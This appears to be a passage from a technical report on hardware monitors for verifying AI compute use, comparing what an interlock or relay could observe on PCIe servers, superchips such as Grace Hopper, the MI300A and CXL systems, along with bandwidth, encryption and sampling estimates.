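The MI300A has 128 external lanes. Half can carry only Infinity Fabric, and the other half can carry either Infinity Fabric or PCIe 5.0. AMD groups them into eight links of 64 GB/s in each direction. Schieffer and colleagues describe how El Capitan's nodes, which have four APUs each, use them:

| Connection | Links | Theoretical bandwidth each way |
|---|---|---|
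| Infinity Fabric to each of the three other APUs | 2 per neighbor | 128 GB/s per neighbor |
| PCIe to a network card | 1 per APU | 50 GB/s |
| PCIe to storage | 1 per node | 8 GB/s |

The links between APUs carry ordinary memory accesses as well as large transfers. A GPU can read another APU's HBM with the same instruction it uses for its own. Reading a neighbor's memory instead of local memory raises latency from 346 to 690 nanoseconds for the GPU and from 240 to 500 for the CPU. When a GPU kernel worked directly on arrays in a neighbor's memory, Schieffer and colleagues measured 103 to 104 GB/s for each of the three neighbors, or 81 percent of the theoretical bandwidth. AMD's explicit copy function reached 90 GB/s.

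A monitor at the edge of one package would therefore have to handle 384 GB/s each way from the other APUs and 50 GB/s from the network. The total is close to NVLink-C2C's 450 GB/s each way, but it includes no traffic between the APU's own CPU and GPU. The monitor could record a model's weights as they arrive from the network, but not which kernels the CPU then starts or what the CPU does to the weights before the GPU uses them, so it would have to treat the CPU and GPU together as one black box.

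On a superchip, NVLink-C2C runs between two packages, so its wires are outside both chips, although inserting another part there would be hard. On the MI300A, the equivalent wires run through the I/O dies and the connections between them. AMD's specifications list a socket for the chip, so an outside company might be able to build an adapter that fits under the chip, but the adapter would reach only power and the external lanes. A guarantee processor would have to be part of the package, which AMD designs, to sit between the CPU and the GPU.

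### The same tests on Grace Hopper and CXL

Compute Express Link (CXL), an open standard that runs over the same physical wiring as PCIe, offers a third route to coherent memory. So far, companies use it mainly to add memory to servers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (Wang, Mahar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of benchmarks called Heimdall and reports its results on all three kinds of hardware. The table gives the highest bandwidth the CPU cores reached.

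| CPU | Memory | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300A | Its own HBM | 175 GiB/s | 189 GiB/s |
| MI300A | Another APU's HBM | 25 GiB/s | 44 GiB/s |
| Grace | Its own LPDDR5X | 304 GiB/s | 283 GiB/s |
| Grace | Hopper's HBM, over NVLink-C2C | 125 GiB/s | 149 GiB/s |
| Intel Xeon | CXL memory expander | 25 GiB/s | 21 GiB/s |

The MI300A's CPU gets less bandwidth from its HBM than Grace gets from its LPDDR5X, even though HBM is faster. AMD intended most of the HBM's bandwidth for the GPU. But the MI300A's CPU reads this shared HBM 40 percent faster than Grace reads Hopper's memory.

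Some of these figures are open to doubt. Fusco, Khalilov and colleagues reported that Grace read HBM at 53 percent of the link's theoretical speed, or about 240 GB/s. The Heimdall result is equivalent to only 134 GB/s. Wang and colleagues could not explain that low figure or the slow reads between APUs. Both of these results come from CPU threads, and GPUs do much better over the same links.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a faster link between CPU and GPU speeds up a language model. They ran Llama 3 70B, which has about 130 GiB of weights, on a single GPU and kept part of the weights in CPU memory. An H100 on PCIe produced at most 131 tokens per second and spent more than 99 percent of its time copying weights. With the weights in CXL memory, which the H100 could read only about a third as fast, it produced at most 49 tokens per second. A GH200 reached 795, but its GPU also has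 16 GB more HBM than the H100, so the link does not account for the whole difference.

That test did not include the MI300A, and the model would not have fit on one because it needs slightly more than the chip's entire memory and an APU has no separate CPU memory to hold the excess. The weights would have to be split across two APUs, which would put some of the model's traffic on the external Infinity Fabric links. This is the only way in which the MI300A exposes more to a monitor than a superchip does, since a superchip keeps the excess on the module.

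Coherent memory also changes how programs divide their work. *A Preliminary Study on Simultaneous Coscheduling for Discrete GPU vs. Fused GPU* (Gunathilaka, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared a GH200 with an H100 on PCIe. The test program solves large systems of equations with some rows on the CPU and the rest on the GPU, and both processors need the complete updated vector after every step. Dividing the work was fastest for six of eight problems on the GH200, but for only three on the H100. Compared with the better processor working alone, it saved 9 to 15 percent in five of the six GH200 cases and 42 percent in the sixth.

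Language models benefit less from this division of work, because nearly all their arithmetic belongs on the GPU. But a program like this one exchanges data between the CPU and GPU thousands of times during a run, while conventional programs make one large transfer at the start. On the MI300A, all these exchanges would stay inside the package.

### Which current systems merge the two

AMD has not made the MI300A its standard design. The package diagram in AMD's white paper on CDNA 4, its next GPU architecture, labels GPU dies, I/O dies and memory, but no CPU dies. The MI350 series, which uses that architecture, connects to separate host CPUs over PCIe. AMD's Helios rack, announced in 2025, combines GPUs from the next series, the MI400, with separate EPYC server CPUs. AMD does not appear to have announced another data center APU. Intel planned to combine a CPU and GPU in a chip called Falcon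 Shores, but dropped the CPU in 2023 and later decided not to sell the chip.

Nvidia sells its Rubin GPUs with or without a coherent link to the CPU. Vera Rubin joins them to an Nvidia CPU over NVLink-C2C, while HGX Rubin NVL8 is a board of eight GPUs that connects to x86 host CPUs over PCIe. An interlock would be easiest to insert on that PCIe link, although NVLink still joins the eight GPUs to one another.

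Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program, announced in 2025, lets other companies build CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs over NVLink-C2C. Fujitsu and Qualcomm were the first CPU makers to join, and Intel agreed later that year to build x86 CPUs with NVLink. Systems with x86 CPUs could bring coherent designs to customers who need x86 software. A company other than Nvidia would also control one end of the link.

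Nvidia's desktop chip, GB10, uses NVLink-C2C to connect its CPU and GPU dies, as a superchip does, but both dies are in one package. For anyone who wants to insert a separate secure processor between the CPU and GPU, GB10 is therefore closer to the MI300A than to Grace Hopper.

| System | Coherent CPU and accelerator | Where the connection runs |
|---|---|---|
| MI300A, GB10 | Yes | Inside one package |
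| Grace Hopper, Grace Blackwell, Vera Rubin | Yes | Between packages on a module |
| CXL accelerators | Yes | Over PCIe wiring |
| MI350 series, HGX Rubin NVL8 | No | Over PCIe wiring |

CXL accelerators would be the most convenient coherent design for a separate monitor, because they could keep PCIe's slots and connectors. But *Cohet* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as largely confined to experimental systems with FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. CXL could greatly speed up small transfers. When an accelerator fetched a single cache line, CXL had 68 percent lower latency than DMA and 14.4 times the bandwidth. But large AI accelerators mostly move data in bulk, where DMA already works well, and Nvidia and AMD have faster links of their own.

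## What a monitor outside a superchip no longer sees

In a PCIe server, a monitor on the host link sees what the GPU will receive, because the CPU has already decrypted the files, turned text into numbers and prepared the code. A monitor outside a superchip can record what enters through the module's remaining ports before the CPU processes it, but it cannot see what the CPU does with that material or anything the CPU and GPU then exchange.

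### One job on two machines

The example here is a company that serves a language model to customers and sometimes trains it further. The table compares a monitor between the PCIe switch and the GPU with one that covers every wire leaving a superchip module.

| Flow | Host link of a PCIe server | Wires outside a superchip |
|---|---|---|
| Loading weights | Every load into HBM | The first arrival from disk or network |
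| Submitting work | Kernel code and every command | Program files at the start, then nothing |
| Page-table updates | The driver's changes to the GPU's table | Nothing |
| Model data that doesn't fit in HBM | Repeated transfers | Nothing |
| Preprocessing on the CPU | The finished input | The raw input, often encrypted |
| Optimizer steps on the CPU | Gradients out, new weights back | Nothing |

Weights have to come from a disk or another machine, so they cross an outside wire at least once on either system. After that, a superchip's CPU can keep them in its own memory and reload them at any time. Nvidia lists running several models as one use of the shared memory in Vera Rubin, which has 1.5 TB of CPU memory, enough for ten models of 140 GB each. The GPUs could switch between them with no sign of it on the outside wires.

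A PCIe monitor could log each command that launches a kernel, though some programs run far more kernels than they send commands. *DAK* (Lin, Guo and Lin, 2026), a system for running models too large for HBM, records the sequence of kernels for one token as a CUDA graph and replays it for every further token. The recording and each replay command would still cross PCIe, but on a superchip they stay on the module. Petrie and Aarne's plan to have developers declare each operation is affected most, because a monitor outside the module has no commands to compare with the declarations and cannot hold back any that break the rules.

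Page-table updates are small, but a monitor can use them to interpret the rest of the traffic. In a PCIe server, the driver changes the GPU's page table through writes or commands that cross the host link. A monitor that followed them could, in principle, track which addresses hold weights and which hold the KV cache. A superchip's shared page table is in the CPU's memory, and the operating system can change it without sending anything outside the superchip.

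Preprocessing turns a customer's text into token numbers. A monitor on a PCIe link between CPU and GPU would record those numbers, but one outside the module may record only ciphertext, because web traffic usually arrives encrypted. Some input also originates inside the module. For example, an AI agent might write a program that the CPU runs, and the program's output becomes part of the next prompt. Nvidia lists such agentic workflows among the Vera CPU's tasks, along with scheduling and preparing data for the GPUs.

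Training can also divide its work between the two processors. In *SuperOffload*, Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) count 16 bytes of memory per parameter in ordinary mixed-precision training. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient (the correction computed from the latest batch of data) takes 2, and the optimizer, which turns gradients into new weights, takes 12. A GPU with 96 GB can therefore train a model of only about 6 billion parameters by itself. SuperOffload keeps the optimizer's data in Grace's memory and runs the updates on Grace, so one GH200 can train a model with 25 billion parameters.

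ZeRO-Offload, an older method for PCIe servers, sends 2 bytes of gradient per parameter over the host link to the CPU at each step and 2 bytes of new weight back. For a model with 25 billion parameters, that is 100 GB per step. A monitor on the link could fingerprint each new set of weights and so document the training run as it happened. On a superchip, the same exchange produces no traffic outside the superchip.

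### A 70-billion-parameter model on one GH200

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B take 140 GB. A GH200 has 96 GB of HBM, so at least 44 GB must stay in Grace's memory.

Nvidia's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing* demonstrates this case. The usual loading command fails with an out-of-memory error. With a few added lines that make PyTorch use managed memory, the same command works and the model answers a prompt. The program contains no instruction to copy data between the processors.

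The 44 GB figure mixes decimal and binary gigabytes. The error message gives the GPU's capacity as 95 GiB, or 102 GB, which would reduce the excess to about 38 GB. But the KV cache soon uses up the difference, since Nvidia puts it at about 40 GB for one user with a context of 128,000 tokens. Lin and colleagues calculate that with 32 requests of 1,024 tokens each, 40 percent of all the data has to go into CPU memory.

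The model generates one token per pass for each request, and every pass uses all the weights. At the 419 GB/s that Xu and colleagues measured, the part in Grace's memory takes

44 GB ÷ 419 GB/s ≈ 0.105 s

to reach the GPU. Hopper can read the other 96 GB from HBM in about 0.024 s, so the link sets the pace. A 500-token answer takes at least 53 seconds and moves 22 TB over NVLink-C2C. The outside wires carry the prompt and the answer, a few kilobytes each.

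On a PCIe server with one 80 GB H100, 60 GB of the weights would not fit. At 64 GB/s, each pass would take at least 0.94 s, and the same answer would take about eight minutes and send 30 TB over the host link. A monitor there could identify the model from the contents and count the passes from the repetition. Lian and colleagues approximate the arithmetic of a pass as

2 × batch size × sequence length × parameters.

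While the model is generating text, each pass handles only the newest token of each request, so the sequence length is 1 and a pass takes 140 billion operations per request. A monitor that counts the passes and knows the batch size, which it might infer from the inputs, can make a fair estimate of the total computation. On the superchip, the passes leave no outside trace from which a monitor could count them.

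The example exaggerates the loss for a large operator. Each GPU in a GB200 has 192 GB of HBM, enough to hold the whole model. The weights would then cross the host link only once even on a PCIe server, and a monitor there would have to rely on the commands. Operators also spread larger models over many GPUs, and the traffic between those GPUs does leave the module.

### Systems that use CPU memory

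*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports running two larger Qwen models on a single GH200 at 8 bits per weight.

| Model size | Weights in Grace's memory | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 122 billion parameters | 68 of 118 GiB | 57% |
| 397 billion parameters | 344 of 378 GiB | 91% |

Yang and Armour estimate that 180 to 330 GiB/s of weights crossed NVLink-C2C. Both models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how evenly the models used their experts. The runs reached only 4 to 22 percent of the throughput that Yang and Armour would have expected from smaller models that fit in HBM. Test scores stayed close to those of the same models on an eight-GPU server. Someone with few superchips could therefore run a very large model on one of them,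 but slowly.

Power draw gave some indication that a model was running from CPU memory. The GPU and its HBM used 200 to 250 W in these runs, compared with 290 to 700 W for models that fit in HBM. But a lightly used GPU also draws less power, so a low reading would not be proof.

Software can recover some of the lost speed. Most systems that keep weights in CPU memory copy them into HBM shortly before the GPU needs them, and the copies compete with the GPU's own reads from HBM. DAK instead has some of the GPU's cores read from Grace's memory straight into their small on-chip memories while the others read from HBM. With a tenth of a 30-billion-parameter model in CPU memory, it read weights at 3,300 GB/s from both memories combined. On GH200, it was up to three times as fast as systems that copy weights in advance.

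In large data centers, operators seem more likely to move the KV cache than the weights. Pie, the system by Xu and colleagues, moves the cache while the GPU works through a model's layers. A server can also move a user's cache to CPU memory while the user stops to read, then fetch it back for the next question instead of recomputing it. Nvidia claims that a GH200 produces the first token of the next answer up to twice as fast as an H100 server with x86 CPUs when running Llama 3 70B. At the speed Xu and colleagues measured, a 40 GB cache would return in about a tenth of a second.

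NVLink-C2C is still a bottleneck for some uses. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) analyzes questions about long documents, where the model reuses a large stored cache to process a short new question. Even on a GB200, moving the cache would take longer than the arithmetic. A busy link is normal in such a system, so heavy traffic alone would not be a reason for suspicion.

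### Why the coherence traffic would be hard to read

A monitor that could read NVLink-C2C would receive the 44 GB of the Llama example as 344 million separate 128-byte cache lines on every pass. With an explicit copy, a command gives the start address and length. When a kernel reads CPU memory directly, there is no such command, and the order of the lines depends on how the GPU schedules thousands of threads.

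Reads served from a cache never cross the link, so the monitor would also have an incomplete record of what the processors did. But Khalilov and colleagues found that Hopper's large second-level cache doesn't hold data from Grace's memory. Several GPU cores that need the same block may therefore each fetch it over the link.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by having the GPU multiply a 98 MB matrix in CPU memory by a second matrix in HBM. In a language model, the number of columns in the second matrix corresponds to the number of tokens the GPU processes together.

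| Columns in the second matrix | Traffic over the link | Relative to the 98 MB matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 103 MB | 1.05 |
| 1,024 | 411 MB | 4.19 |
| 4,096 | 1.64 GB | 16.78 |

The arithmetic also grows sixteenfold from the first row to the last, so for this kernel the traffic would be a decent measure of the work. DAK removes the repetition by having one core fetch each block and pass it to the others. The traffic then stays roughly constant while the arithmetic grows. To estimate the work from the traffic, a monitor would have to know which of these kernels was running.

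Addresses don't identify the data either. Pie gives each layer's cache a new location when it moves the layer, and records the locations in its own table. It also changes how many layers it moves depending on load and other traffic, so the same model can produce different patterns on different days. Operators can divide one Hopper GPU into as many as seven partitions for different programs, and the lines of all seven would be mixed on the link.

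A monitor could resolve this using the page table, the driver's records and the tables kept by programs such as Pie. But all of these are in the CPU's memory, controlled by the software the monitor is supposed to check.

### The black box gets bigger

Petrie and Aarne's interlock treats the accelerator as a black box whose inputs are all recorded. For a monitor outside a superchip, the smallest possible black box contains the CPU, its memory, all the software on it, and one or two GPUs.

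| Unit | Processors | CPU memory and HBM |
|---|---|---|
| H100 on PCIe | 1 GPU | 80 GB |
| GH200 | 1 CPU, 1 GPU | 576 GB |
| GB200 | 1 CPU, 2 GPUs | 864 GB |
| Vera Rubin | 1 CPU, 2 GPUs | about 2.1 TB |

The size of a superchip's memory matters for one of the audits that Petrie and Aarne consider. The monitoring hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores only their hashes. Later, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data needed to show how one led to the next. Reading a snapshot from an H100 over PCIe takes at least 1.25 seconds. A GH200 would need 9 seconds at the same speed, and unless the processors stopped during the read, the snapshot would mix older and newer data. The snapshot would also contain whatever else the CPU was working on, such as customer records and passwords, which the developer has good reason to keep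 from an auditor.

Checking a result by recomputing it also becomes harder. A GPU kernel with known inputs is a fairly self-contained calculation, but on a superchip those inputs come from programs on the CPU. The guarantee processor would have to rerun part of those programs too, and their behavior can depend on timing, other programs and network messages.

A PCIe monitor receives the machine code that the GPU will run, but a monitor outside a superchip may not. AI software often compiles kernels on the CPU while a program is running, so the finished kernel may never have been in any file that entered the module. An auditor would then have to repeat the compilation with the same software and settings, or trust the developer's account of it.

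### How much is really lost

There is still a good argument for using outside monitoring to check limits on large training runs. A superchip can't compute with data it never received, and its CPU adds hardly any arithmetic. Lian and colleagues list Grace at 3 trillion operations per second and Hopper at 990 trillion, a ratio of 1 to 330. An inspector could get a safe upper bound on the computation by assuming that the GPU always runs at full speed and adding 0.3 percent for the CPU. Large training runs also need thousands of modules that constantly exchange data over outside wires.

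The ratio is misleading for inference with few users, where memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. Hopper's memory is only about eight times as fast as Grace's. On consumer PCs, *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) has the CPU compute some layers while the weights of others travel to the GPU. Grace could do the same with the 44 GB of Llama 3 70B's weights in its memory. At the read speed Wang and colleagues measured, reading those weights would take about 0.13 s, only slightly longer than sending them to Hopper. Grace would then do nearly a third of the model's arithmetic. Lin and colleagues see little benefit in this on superchips because the link is nearly as fast as the CPU's memory, but it would slow inference only slightly.

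It is true that all outside data has to enter at some point, but the module can store it for a long time. Take SuperOffload's 25-billion-parameter model, which needs 400 GB for training. A GH200 would have room for another 100 GB of training text, or 25 billion tokens at 4 bytes each. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so one pass through the text needs

6 × 25 billion × 25 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ operations.

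That would take 44 days at Hopper's full speed, and longer in practice. The module would need no outside data during that time. A monitor on a PCIe server could stop such a run by withholding the next command, but a monitor outside a superchip would need to control the module's power.

This run uses less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ operations above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A treaty that only caps the computation behind the largest models could probably work despite the bigger black box. A ban on running or fine-tuning a particular model would be much harder to enforce from outside, because the module may have received the encrypted weights months earlier and a single superchip may be enough.

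## Putting a separate processor on the CPU-to-GPU link itself

A relay chip between Grace and Hopper could record most of what a monitor on PCIe would have recorded. It would receive every message between the two processors, check it and pass it on. Two research teams have built devices of this kind for PCIe. Nobody appears to have published one for NVLink-C2C, so any assessment of a relay there has to be inferred from what is known about the link.

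### Two gatekeepers on PCIe

Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, describe a design called HETEE, which protects a customer's data on GPUs in someone else's data center. A small separate computer, the security controller, manages the PCIe switches that the GPUs are connected to. When a customer asks for a protected GPU, the controller reconfigures the switch so that the host can no longer reach that GPU. The work then takes a detour:

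1. The customer encrypts and signs the code and data, and the host puts them in a queue in the controller's memory.
2. The controller checks the signature and decrypts the contents.
3. The controller runs the GPU driver itself and sends the work to the GPU.
4. The controller encrypts the results and returns them to the host.
5. Before the host gets the GPU back, the controller clears it.

The last step, clearing the accelerator, is difficult. A standard reset command took 71 milliseconds but cleared only the current process's resources. Clearing everything required switching the power off, which took minutes. Petrie and Aarne's interlock also depends on a cleared accelerator, so it would involve the same choice between a fast, partial reset and a slow, complete one.

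In tests on a single GPU, HETEE reduced throughput by an average of 12.34 percent for inference and 9.87 percent for training. A single inference took more than twice as long as usual. Throughput fell most with small batches. AlexNet, an old image classifier, ran at 60 percent of its normal speed with 16 images at a time. The prototype was incomplete because Zhu and colleagues found no GPU driver for the Arm cores in their controller. The controller decrypted each task and returned it to the host, which ran the GPU. The tests therefore roughly measure the delay added by sending tasks through the controller, but the prototype did not isolate the GPU from the host.

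Zhu and colleagues estimated that the extra hardware for eight GPUs would cost $2,779. That was about 4 percent of the price of eight V100s, then Nvidia's top data center GPU, and 17 percent of the price of eight cheap P4s. For expensive GPUs, the added cost is within the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable when regulation requires the hardware.

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts its controller where an interlock would go, directly between the accelerator and the PCIe bus. The controller reads the type, sender, recipient and address in every packet's header and looks them up in two tables of rules. Depending on the result, it blocks the packet, lets it through, checks its integrity, or both decrypts it and checks its integrity. The controller and the accelerator share a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors.

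The ccAI prototype, built on an FPGA, worked with three Nvidia GPUs, a Tenstorrent processor and a GPU from the Chinese company Enflame without changes to their drivers. Total response times rose by 0.05 to 5.67 percent in the main tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. The wait for the first token rose by up to 6.1 percent. The overhead was below 1 percent for single requests and about 5 percent for batches of 24 or more.

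These figures are low largely because the model fits in the GPU's memory, so little crosses PCIe once it has loaded. When Wang and colleagues restricted the GPU's memory and forced it to swap its KV cache to the CPU, performance fell to about 83 percent with or without ccAI, and the controller added less than 2 percent overhead. That is encouraging for offloaded workloads, although the cache in the test was only 3 GB.

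Without its optimizations, ccAI took roughly nine times as long to respond. Software on the CPU queried the controller for the address and size of each transfer and sent a separate notice for every piece of data it had encrypted. Wang and colleagues removed most of the delay by batching these queries and notices and by speeding up encryption with special CPU instructions and extra threads. On a coherent link, hardware issues a request for each cache line as a program needs it, and no driver can batch the requests.

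Both designs protect the customer from the machine's operator. ccAI trusts the customer's software on the CPU and forwards whatever it sends, whereas a guarantee processor would have to check that software. ccAI shows that a separate chip can intercept and filter an accelerator's traffic with acceptable overhead, but it does not determine what the accelerator is computing. HETEE comes closer to a guarantee processor because its controller receives the code and launches it.

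### What a relay on NVLink-C2C would receive

The relay would have good coverage, because weights on their way from Grace's memory to Hopper, kernel code, launch commands and results would all pass through it. On Grace Hopper, the PCIe ports belong to Grace, so data that a network card writes into HBM would also pass through the relay. When Hopper sends Grace a request to translate a virtual address, the request and the reply both cross the link, and they would help in interpreting the other traffic.

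The main gap in the relay's coverage is NVLink, which lets other GPUs write into Hopper's memory without using NVLink-C2C, as they can in an eight-GPU PCIe server. They can also read Grace's memory through the local Hopper, a feature Evans presented as Extended GPU Memory. Those accesses to Grace would cross the relay, but they would be hard to distinguish from Hopper's own unless the messages identify the original sender.

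ccAI's designers name two conditions for moving their controller to another kind of connection. The connection must carry requests in a basic unit like a PCIe packet, and each unit must have readable metadata in an open format. NVLink-C2C meets the first condition, since processors exchange individual coherence messages. It meets the second only in part. Arm publishes the CHI protocol that these messages follow, but Nvidia does not appear to have published how it encodes them on the wires.

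### Getting the chip onto the module

A finished superchip has no place for a relay, so adding one would require cutting the wires between the two packages and attaching a new chip to both ends. The link has 90 data wires in each direction, so the relay would need 180 data wires toward Grace and another 180 toward Hopper, plus clock wires for both sides. In practice, this means designing a new module.

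A passive tap would need fewer connections because it only receives data, but it could not block anything. It would also take some of the signal, and there is little to spare. In Nvidia's earlier test link, the fastest part of the signal lost 8.5 decibels over 80 millimeters of board and package wiring, so it arrived with about 38 percent of its voltage. The receiver could read each bit reliably for 42 percent of the bit's duration, compared with 77 percent on a 10-millimeter link inside one package. NVLink-C2C runs 60 percent faster than that test link.

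The relay would have to regenerate the signal instead. Doubleword distinguishes a redriver, which amplifies the analog signal, from a retimer, which decodes the bits and sends them again. A relay is a retimer with a checking processor in the middle. It receives and retransmits each bit, so the original link becomes two complete links. One advantage is that a relay halfway between the packages would halve the distance each link has to cover. Running longer wires to a box outside the module would be much harder, because NVLink-C2C's single-ended signals depend on a clean electrical ground that both ends share.

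An FPGA would be a poor basis for a relay, although Petrie and Aarne like FPGAs because outsiders can audit their configuration. FPGAs' high-speed ports normally use pairs of wires, while Nvidia's link uses single-ended signals. Capacity is another problem. ccAI's controller uses 218,600 of its FPGA's basic logic elements to serve a connection that carries 32 GB/s each way, and NVLink-C2C carries 14 times as much. If the logic grew in proportion, a relay would need about 3 million elements. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a relay needs a custom chip.

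### Power and encryption

Power is not a serious obstacle. A fully loaded link uses about 9.4 W at Nvidia's 1.3 picojoules per bit, and a relay would add at least that much because every bit would cross two links. The B200 GPU produces up to 1,200 W of heat, so the extra transceivers would add less than 1 percent to that. The checking logic and its buffers would use additional power.

If most of the traffic goes to and from Grace's memory, the link would seldom run at full load, because that memory has a maximum bandwidth of 546 GB/s. Before the chip existed in silicon, Evans reported a combined 506 GB/s when Hopper both read and wrote that memory. A relay must still be able to handle the link's full 900 GB/s, because some traffic comes from caches or involves HBM.

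Encryption needs more work per byte. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 50 operations per byte for AES-256, the standard cipher. AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the data, adds half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare the result with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers:

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%.

They round this to 3 percent. Their PCIe calculation misprints the bandwidth as 3,000 GB/s, the figure for HBM, but its result of 0.5 percent fits the 128 GB/s of PCIe. The table extends both estimates to Vera Rubin, assuming its link uses as much energy per bit as Grace Hopper's.

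| | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 9.4 W | 18.7 W |
| Two links with a relay between them | 18.7 W | 37.4 W |
| AES-GCM operations per second | 67.5 trillion | 135 trillion |
| Share of an H100's integer throughput | 3.4% | 6.8% |

If the GPU did the encryption at its usual efficiency, it would use about 24 W, or 3.4 percent of an H100's 700 W. Dedicated circuits should need considerably less, and network cards already include them. Petrie and Aarne also note that hardware can compute the cipher's key stream before the data arrives, leaving only a simple combining step that adds almost no delay.

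If the relay encrypted its output, Grace and Hopper would need matching circuits and keys to read it. A single enclosure around both packages and the relay would also leave no exposed wire for encryption to protect. If the two processors encrypted the link themselves, the relay would receive ciphertext and need keys from Nvidia to read it.

### Delay on every cache line

A GPU read of Grace's memory would cross the relay twice, once as a request and once as a reply. If the GPU first has to get the physical address from Grace, there would be four crossings. Suppose each crossing adds 50 nanoseconds, a figure that has not been measured. An ordinary read would then take 100 nanoseconds longer, and a read that needs address translation would take 200 nanoseconds longer.

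Coherent CXL devices give a rough idea of the delay involved. In the Heimdall tests, Wang and colleagues measured latencies of 200 to 300 nanoseconds for memory behind a dedicated CXL controller chip and over 500 nanoseconds for memory shared by several machines. FPGA controllers were slower than the dedicated chips. These figures include the time to read the memory, so they don't measure the delay a relay would add, but they show that the design of a controller in a coherent path can add hundreds of nanoseconds.

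GPUs hide latency by keeping many reads in progress at once. To maintain 450 GB/s despite an extra 100 nanoseconds, the hardware needs another

450 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 100 × 10⁻⁹ s = 45,000 bytes

in flight, or about 350 cache lines. If it cannot track that many, bandwidth falls from B to

B × L ÷ (L + D),

where L is the original latency and D the added delay. With an original latency of 800 nanoseconds, also an assumed figure, 450 GB/s would become 400 GB/s.

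Most AI work could tolerate an 11 percent loss. Models whose weights fit in HBM would barely be affected, and systems like Pie fetch data before the GPU needs it. Programs in which the CPU and GPU constantly exchange small values would slow down more, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

These estimates leave little time for checking. In each direction, a new 128-byte line can arrive every 0.28 nanoseconds. A line holds only 64 weights at 16 bits each, so the relay would need many lines to identify what a program is doing. The program may not request the later lines until it has received the earlier ones, so the relay would have to forward the data first and check it afterward. Finding a violation a few seconds late does little harm if the rule limits the total size of a training run, but a rule that forbids a particular model from running would be harder to enforce.

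### Rules that keep the processors from freezing

A coherent link carries several classes of message. Some request a cache line, some ask the other side to give up its copy, and some deliver data or confirm that a step is complete. A relay that stored them all in one queue could deadlock the system. For example, the first message in the queue might be a request that Hopper cannot accept until it finishes an earlier task. If the reply Hopper needs to finish that task is behind the request, neither message can move.

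CHI avoids this with separate channels, and a relay would need separate buffers to preserve them. It would also have to keep certain messages in order. If a command to discard a line overtook the delivery of that line, Hopper could store the old value after confirming that it had no copy. PCIe also has ordering rules, but PCIe switch makers have followed them for two decades, and any company that joins the standards body can get the specification.

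These rules limit what a relay could safely block. On PCIe, ccAI can drop a packet from an unauthorized sender. On a coherent link, a processor that has requested a cache line waits for an answer, and other processors may have to wait for the same line. If the relay withheld the reply, Grace and Hopper could both stall. The relay could instead return an error, which CHI allows, but an unexpected error might crash the program or the whole operating system. The safest way to enforce a policy would be to stop the job in an orderly way through the driver, or to shut down the module. A much simpler device that controls the power could handle the shutdown.

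All of this is possible. Chip designers build coherent switches and test them for such deadlocks, and AMD's Infinity Fabric forwards similar messages through several dies. But a relay from an outside company would need access to Nvidia's detailed rules and long testing with Nvidia's processors. The rules could also change with each generation, so an interlock would lose much of the portability that made it attractive.

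### Checking only a sample

A relay could examine a small random selection of lines. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock too slow to encrypt all traffic could check the authenticity of a pseudorandom part of it, with a small fraction of the work. Their check confirms that data came from another guarantee processor, but checking what the data is for would require more than that.

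Sampling suits large transfers. If the relay examines each line with probability p, the chance that it misses all k lines of a forbidden transfer is

(1 − p)^k.

The 44 GB of Llama weights that would not fit in Hopper's HBM occupy 344 million lines, so a sample of one line in a million would include about 344 of them on every pass. The relay could compare these lines with fingerprints of weights the developer has declared. At full load, it would have to examine only about 3,500 lines per second in each direction.

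Sampling would usually miss small messages. A launch command that fills four lines has a 4 in 1 million chance of being sampled. A program that sends a thousand such commands per second would produce about 346 samples a day, enough to detect sustained activity but not to reconstruct the program. Much of the traffic also has no fingerprint to compare samples against. The KV cache, for example, is new for every conversation, so a relay could verify a sampled line of it only by repeating the calculation that produced it.

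Sampling reduces the work of checking, but the relay must still forward every line. It still needs 360 data connections, must follow the coherence rules and delays every line. Nvidia could avoid these problems by having Grace or Hopper copy random lines to an outside monitor, but an inspector would then have to trust Nvidia's hardware to choose the lines at random.

### A chip that belongs on the link

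Other companies can legitimately connect their chips to NVLink-C2C. In 2022, Nvidia wrote that "anyone can build custom chiplets using NVLink-C2C" to connect to its processors. The processors it listed included data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own CPUs. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia opens up NVLink for chiplets to take on PCI Express*, Arm's Chris Bergey also said that one purpose of Arm's work with Nvidia was to link CPUs, GPUs and DPUs. The wording on Nvidia's NVLink-C2C product page is now narrower and refers to products built with Nvidia's partners.

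The current route is NVLink Fusion, the program under which Fujitsu and Qualcomm planned to build CPUs for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia says the program also lets custom accelerators join its NVLink network. xpu.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) lists Astera among the licensees. Astera makes interconnect chips, including PCIe retimers, and its experience is probably the closest match for a relay, but there is no sign that it plans one.

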